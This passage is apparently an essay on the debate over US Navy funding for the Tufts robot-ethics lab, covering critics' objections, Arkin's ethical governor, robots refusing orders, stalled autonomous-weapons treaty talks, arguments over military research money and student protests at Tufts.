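It is unclear whether any of the lab's code has gone to a military laboratory or a contractor. Research software can change hands without a public record, so the published papers cannot settle the question. The project's final report to ONR, licences for DIARC and any later defense contracts that name the software would be better evidence.

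## Should the military pay for machine ethics?

Noel Sharkey, an AI scientist, and Peter Suderman, a writer for the magazine Reason, responded to the Navy's 2014 grant. Most others in this debate were discussing autonomous weapons or military research funding in general, and did not mention Tufts. Their arguments against armed robots may not apply well to a project on robot medics, but arguments against military funding apply even if the robots are harmless.

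### Does a moral robot have to care?

Sharkey told Defense One that he did not think the researchers would ever end up with a moral robot, and Smithsonian magazine's *Can Killer Robots Learn to Follow the Rules of War?* repeated the remark. He argued that morality requires agency, and that agency requires understanding others and knowing "what it means to suffer". Engineers can install ethical rules in a robot, he said, "but it won't really care".

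The team's definition of moral competence avoids this objection because it covers only what a robot can do with norms and does not require feelings. Briggs and Scheutz wrote in Scientific American, in *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, that robots are "sophisticated mechanical tools for which humans must take responsibility". Sharkey and the lab therefore largely agree about what a robot is, but they still disagree about whether good behaviour is enough to trust one with a serious decision.

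The robot's behaviour is most of what matters to an injured Marine. But Sharkey's point is stronger when a robot faces a situation its designers did not plan for. A medic who cares about a patient will look for problems that aren't on any checklist. The lab's small robot, which walked off a table because someone promised to catch it, checked only what it was programmed to check. Better software can cover more cases, but it is hard to see how anyone could test for cases nobody has thought of.

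The word "moral" may also lead people to trust a robot too much. Briggs and Scheutz describe an experiment in which a robot showed off a tower of cans it had built and a person then told it to knock the tower down. When the robot obeyed, every participant had it destroy the tower. When it protested, and eventually knelt and made a sobbing noise, 12 of 23 participants left the tower standing. In *Getting Robots to Say No* (2016), a Scientific American podcast, Briggs said some of those 12 may have given up because they thought the robot couldn't do the task. The result is therefore weak evidence of sympathy, but it does show that a machine with no feelings can change people's minds by acting as if it had them. Briggs and Scheutz themselves warn against overconfidence in robots' moral capabilities.

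### Whose morality would the robot follow?

In Reason's *The Problem of Military Robot Ethics*, Suderman objected that the morality of war is "too murky and too widely disputed to install in a machine". He argued that people could not even agree about targeted killing by drones, which humans controlled almost entirely. He could imagine rules that worked like the safety cut-outs on ordinary machines, but not an attack drone that made its own judgments of right and wrong. He doubted that even an unarmed military robot could have a meaningful moral system. The enormous improvement in AI since 2014 does not answer his objection, because the disagreement is about values.

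One reply is that armies already operate without moral agreement. Soldiers who disagree about a war still follow the same rules of engagement. Scheutz similarly told GCN that robots might simulate several ethical systems to understand people who reason differently, but that the same system would always guide their own actions. This would make a robot more predictable, but it would not satisfy anyone who thinks the military has chosen the wrong rules.

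The other reply is that the project was about rescue, medical care and similar work, where disputes over targeted killing don't arise. But not all of the grant's supporters relied on this argument. Shepp thought the research was worth the money because robotic warfare had arrived to some extent and mistakes would be so dangerous.

The non-combat aim does not seem to bind anyone. Neither ONR's call for proposals nor Defense Department policy rules out use in weapons. The team's commitment to open-source software, admirable in other ways, weakens the limit further, because standard open-source licences do not let authors forbid military use, so an army could legally adapt whatever the team releases. The aim fairly describes what the researchers worked on, but restricting what others do with the results would take a clause in the grant or a special licence, and there is no sign of either.

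### Would robots commit fewer war crimes?

Ronald Arkin, the Georgia Tech roboticist who worked with Scheutz on robots for people with Parkinson's disease, has defended a much more direct military use of machine ethics. Arkin began research on ethical robots in 2006 with a Defense Department grant. *Seeking the ethical robot* (McNally, 2014) describes a talk in which he told Army researchers that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He said they would not panic or take revenge, and could act when there was no time to consult a person, for instance if a weapon in its last seconds of flight detected a school bus.

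Arkin said that nobody would give robots human moral reasoning any time soon and that he didn't "know how to program a robot to be good". He proposed instead to add constraints that would make a robot refuse some actions, and to use it only in narrow circumstances such as perimeter protection, countering snipers and clearing rooms. Clearing rooms seems an odd choice, since a robot would have to tell a fighter from a frightened resident in a second or two.

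Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, answered this kind of argument in 2014 on the blog Duck of Minerva. Some speakers at a United Nations meeting had claimed that autonomous weapons, unlike soldiers, would never commit rape. Carpenter replied that they were assuming soldiers rape on their own initiative, when states have often ordered them to. In the Bosnian war, soldiers were threatened with castration or death if they refused to rape. A machine would almost certainly carry out such an order, which a human soldier may refuse.

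Carpenter cited figures from the Harvard researcher Dara Cohen on 86 major civil wars between 1980 and 2009. State forces reportedly committed rape in 67 of them, and 85 per cent of those 67, or about 57, included reports of rape in detention. This is strong evidence that states' own forces are often responsible, but weaker evidence that they were following orders, because guards can abuse prisoners without being told to. The figures therefore cannot show whether obedient machines would prevent more atrocities than they made possible.

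The blogger Filip Spagnoli, whom Shepp quoted, thought that immoral programming would be easier to solve than the prejudices of scores of soldiers and commanders, because programmers are no harder to monitor than leaders. That is plausible in a country where courts and legislators can inspect the software. Spagnoli admitted that no one could do much about dictators. Even in a democracy, though, relying on a few programmers leaves fewer people in a position to refuse an order or report it.

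Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, thinks Arkin could be right about some kinds of combat. In Ethics & International Affairs' *EIA Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), he said that a machine might well distinguish military from civilian targets under the sea or in high-speed air combat, but that doing so in a counterinsurgency was a "very futuristic scenario". Sparrow would object even to a machine that could tell them apart. He argues that firebombing an enemy kindergarten would be wrong even if it shortened a war and saved lives overall, and that sending a machine to decide whom to kill may similarly fail to show the respect that people are owed even in war. He concedes that this intuition rests partly on convention and could fade.

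In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) reject the idea that taking emotion out of killing makes it more moral, and point out that some of history's darkest episodes involved systematic killing. Their argument and Sparrow's are about weapons, so neither is a reason to object to a robot that carries medicine.

### Could a robot refuse its owner?

Scheutz's public argument for disobedient robots looks like an answer to Carpenter. If the danger is that machines will do whatever they are told, they should be taught to refuse. In *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"*, an essay that disclosed funding from ONR and NSF, Scheutz wrote that "robots must be able to disobey in order to obey". For example, a robot car should refuse to reverse over a sleeping dog, and a kitchen robot holding a knife should refuse to walk into the chef.

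Scheutz and Briggs used similar examples in their Scientific American article. A distracted owner tells a household robot to pour olive oil without noticing that it is still beside the hot stove. A prankster orders a care robot to fetch a pizza while the elderly woman it looks after is asleep on a park bench. In these cases the person giving the order has made a mistake or has no right to give it, and the robot serves its owner better by refusing. None of the examples involves the case that worried Carpenter, in which the owner fully understands the harm and wants it done.

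The podcast's host, Steve Mirsky, came close to raising it when he asked Briggs about soldiers' duty to use judgment when given an illegal order. Briggs pointed to Arkin's "ethical governor", a program that checks a proposed use of lethal force against a formal version of the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Arkin named it after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. The owner of Arkin's governor can adjust it, just as a steam engine's owner can adjust the mechanical one.

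Suppose a sergeant orders an armed robot to shoot prisoners. If the army has programmed it never to do so, and the sergeant can't change the program, the robot will refuse. The same rule would protect the prisoners from a rogue general. But if the government itself wants the prisoners dead, it can have the rule removed before anyone gives the order. The robot can't refuse an owner who controls its norms, and Scheutz himself left the norms to whoever deploys the robot.

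Arkin and Carpenter are therefore both right, but about different governments. The harder case is a generally law-abiding government that starts to bend the rules. A human soldier's duty to refuse comes from law and conscience, which a commander cannot change. A robot would have something comparable only if someone outside the chain of command controlled part of its software, or at least saw every change to it. The Senate committee's bill would require a record of a weapon's targeting logic, which might help investigators after a strike but would not prevent it.

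Homayounnejad and Overill discuss the refusal demonstration alongside this problem. They note that militaries could program future humanoid robots to torture, and that some leaders have thought torture justified. A philosopher's blog post, *the robots of deon* (2026), offers the opinion that the present US government is "probably not interested in ethical war machines".

Scheutz expected robots' norms to conform with international law, but there is still no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 and could not agree to negotiate binding rules, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. More than 100 states wanted a new law. But the convention works by consensus, and the talks broke down over Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny's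 *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting. Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, adds that the United States and Israel also opposed a binding treaty. The conference only asked countries to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument by 2028, which may carry no legal obligations. The existing laws of war still apply to these weapons, but for now each military decides how to implement those laws in software.

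### The objection to the money itself

Some researchers refuse military money whatever the project. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who taught mathematics at Tufts from 1978 to 1984, is probably the best known. His early research was on cognitive maps, the mental maps people use to find their way around. During a DARPA-funded postdoctoral year, Kuipers discovered that the main interest in this work came from military agencies that wanted to build intelligent cruise missiles, according to the University of Michigan's *Benjamin Kuipers*. He did not want his life's work to contribute to war, and explained the decision in an essay, *Why don't I take military funding?*

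Kuipers does not condemn people who accept military funding, and he agrees that military agencies fund some "virtuous research". He refuses all of it to show that a computer scientist can have a successful career without it. Trinity News quotes him as saying that "a testimony has to be clear and visible to be useful". The argument that robot medics are benign would therefore not change his mind.

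Sparrow is concerned about how much of the field the military funds. He said in the interview that military programmes fund "the vast majority of cutting-edge robotics research", but gave no figure. *Military Funding and Scientific Research*, a 2015 MIT OpenCourseWare handout, includes estimates by Subrata Ghoshroy, a critic of military research spending, that put the Pentagon's share of university research at 75 per cent in mechanical engineering and 72 per cent in electrical engineering, but only 30 per cent in mathematics and computer science. Robotics draws on all of these fields, so Sparrow could be right, but the estimates don't give the military's share of robotics research itself.

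Other critics think researchers deceive themselves about what they are working on. In Connecticut Public's *When Robots Can Kill, It's Unclear Who Will Be To Blame* (2014), the military analyst Peter Singer recalled a scientist who was building a baseball-playing robot for the Navy and insisted it had nothing to do with war. Singer wondered whether tracking a fly ball might resemble tracking a missile. Illah Nourbakhsh, one of the few roboticists who had taken no military money, said that a robot able to drive a car and use a jackhammer could also handle an AK-47.

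In *Why I took military funding*, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson (2016) argues for accepting such money. She writes that AFOSR approached her in 2008 about research on cultural variation. In her view, American planners' ignorance of the subject had already caused many Afghan and Iraqi deaths. An acquaintance was appalled and said that she herself studied the evolution of language because nobody could use it for good or ill, but Bryson's proposal to the Air Force was based on research in that field.

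Anyone can use published research, whoever paid for it, so refusing the Navy's money would not keep the results from the Navy. This is a good argument for Bryson's position, at least where the work would have gone ahead anyway. But military money may still affect which research gets done. Bryson admits that it may distort the balance between disciplines, and she took a job in England largely because, as she remembers it, the US was funding only battlefield robotics in her area of AI between 2000 and 2002.

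### Does the sponsor steer the research?

The most detailed evidence comes from *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* by Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024). They assembled 7,187 documents from Defense Department calls for proposals issued between 2007 and 2023, and read selected ones closely, including calls from the MURI programme that funded the Tufts team. In calls for "basic research", the department often mentioned battlefield uses or asked for work relevant to national security. Widder and colleagues conclude that applicants learn to think about problems as the department does, and that the "basic" label lets them avoid thinking about the consequences.

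ONR's 2012 call, with its references to a warship and wounded teammates, fits this description. But a call for proposals shows what a sponsor wants, which may differ from the research it gets. Widder and colleagues did not study the resulting grants, and they present their analysis as indicative. They also found that academics influenced the calls, where new techniques tended to appear shortly after becoming prominent in academia.

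The Tufts lab's publications suggest that the Navy's grant did not create its interest in ethics. Scheutz wrote a chapter on the danger of one-sided emotional bonds with robots for a 2011 book on robot ethics. Briggs presented a paper on machine ethics in July 2012, almost two years before Tufts announced the grant. The Navy could still have shaped the field without changing the mind of anyone in the lab, by choosing researchers who already shared its interests and giving them the means to do more.

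Comparing teams that narrowly won a MURI competition with teams that narrowly lost would give better evidence. If their topics were similar beforehand and only the winners then moved towards military problems, the money probably caused the change. Draft proposals and correspondence with program officers would show whether researchers dropped questions the sponsor disliked. A comparison with civilian-funded groups would show whether they are more likely to study awkward subjects, such as how to stop a military from rewriting its robots' norms. Without such comparisons, the domestic examples in Scheutz's essays are weak evidence, because he may have chosen them to suit a general audience.

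If universities turned the work down, the military could still pay companies to do it. The New Republic reported that DARPA's ASIMOV programme, with $5 million in the agency's 2024 budget request and $22 million to follow in 2025, made awards to the weapons manufacturers RTX and Lockheed Martin. A philosopher from a rejected team called this "kind of an Onion headline", referring to the satirical newspaper. The philosopher had lost out on the money, but the companies do have a conflict of interest. It seems better for the military to fund university research that outsiders can read and criticise, especially now that researchers can also seek NSF funding for related work.

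### Protests at Tufts

Students have protested against military employers at Tufts, though reports of the protests do not mention the HRI Lab. At least 15 people demonstrated on 2 May 2022 against a careers event held by Raytheon BBN, a research subsidiary of the missile manufacturer Raytheon, according to The Tufts Daily's *Students, community members protest Raytheon career event at School of Engineering*. Protesters had objected to a Raytheon booth at a career fair in 2019, and had shut down a recruiting event for General Dynamics, another defense contractor, the week before the Raytheon BBN event. The Tufts Daily also covered a protest at a fair where the US Army, MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory had booths.

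Nick Rabb, a doctoral student in computer science and cognitive science, questioned the Raytheon BBN speakers in 2022 until other students lost patience. He later complained that nothing in the curriculum taught engineering students that others might use their work "for horrible things". This criticism is awkward for a university with a prominent laboratory on robot ethics, but Rabb did not mention the lab or its grants.

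Nobody seems to have published criticism of the lab itself, and Scheutz does not seem to have replied directly to Sharkey, Suderman or Carpenter. The closest thing to a reply is the GCN interview, published in the same month as the grant announcement.
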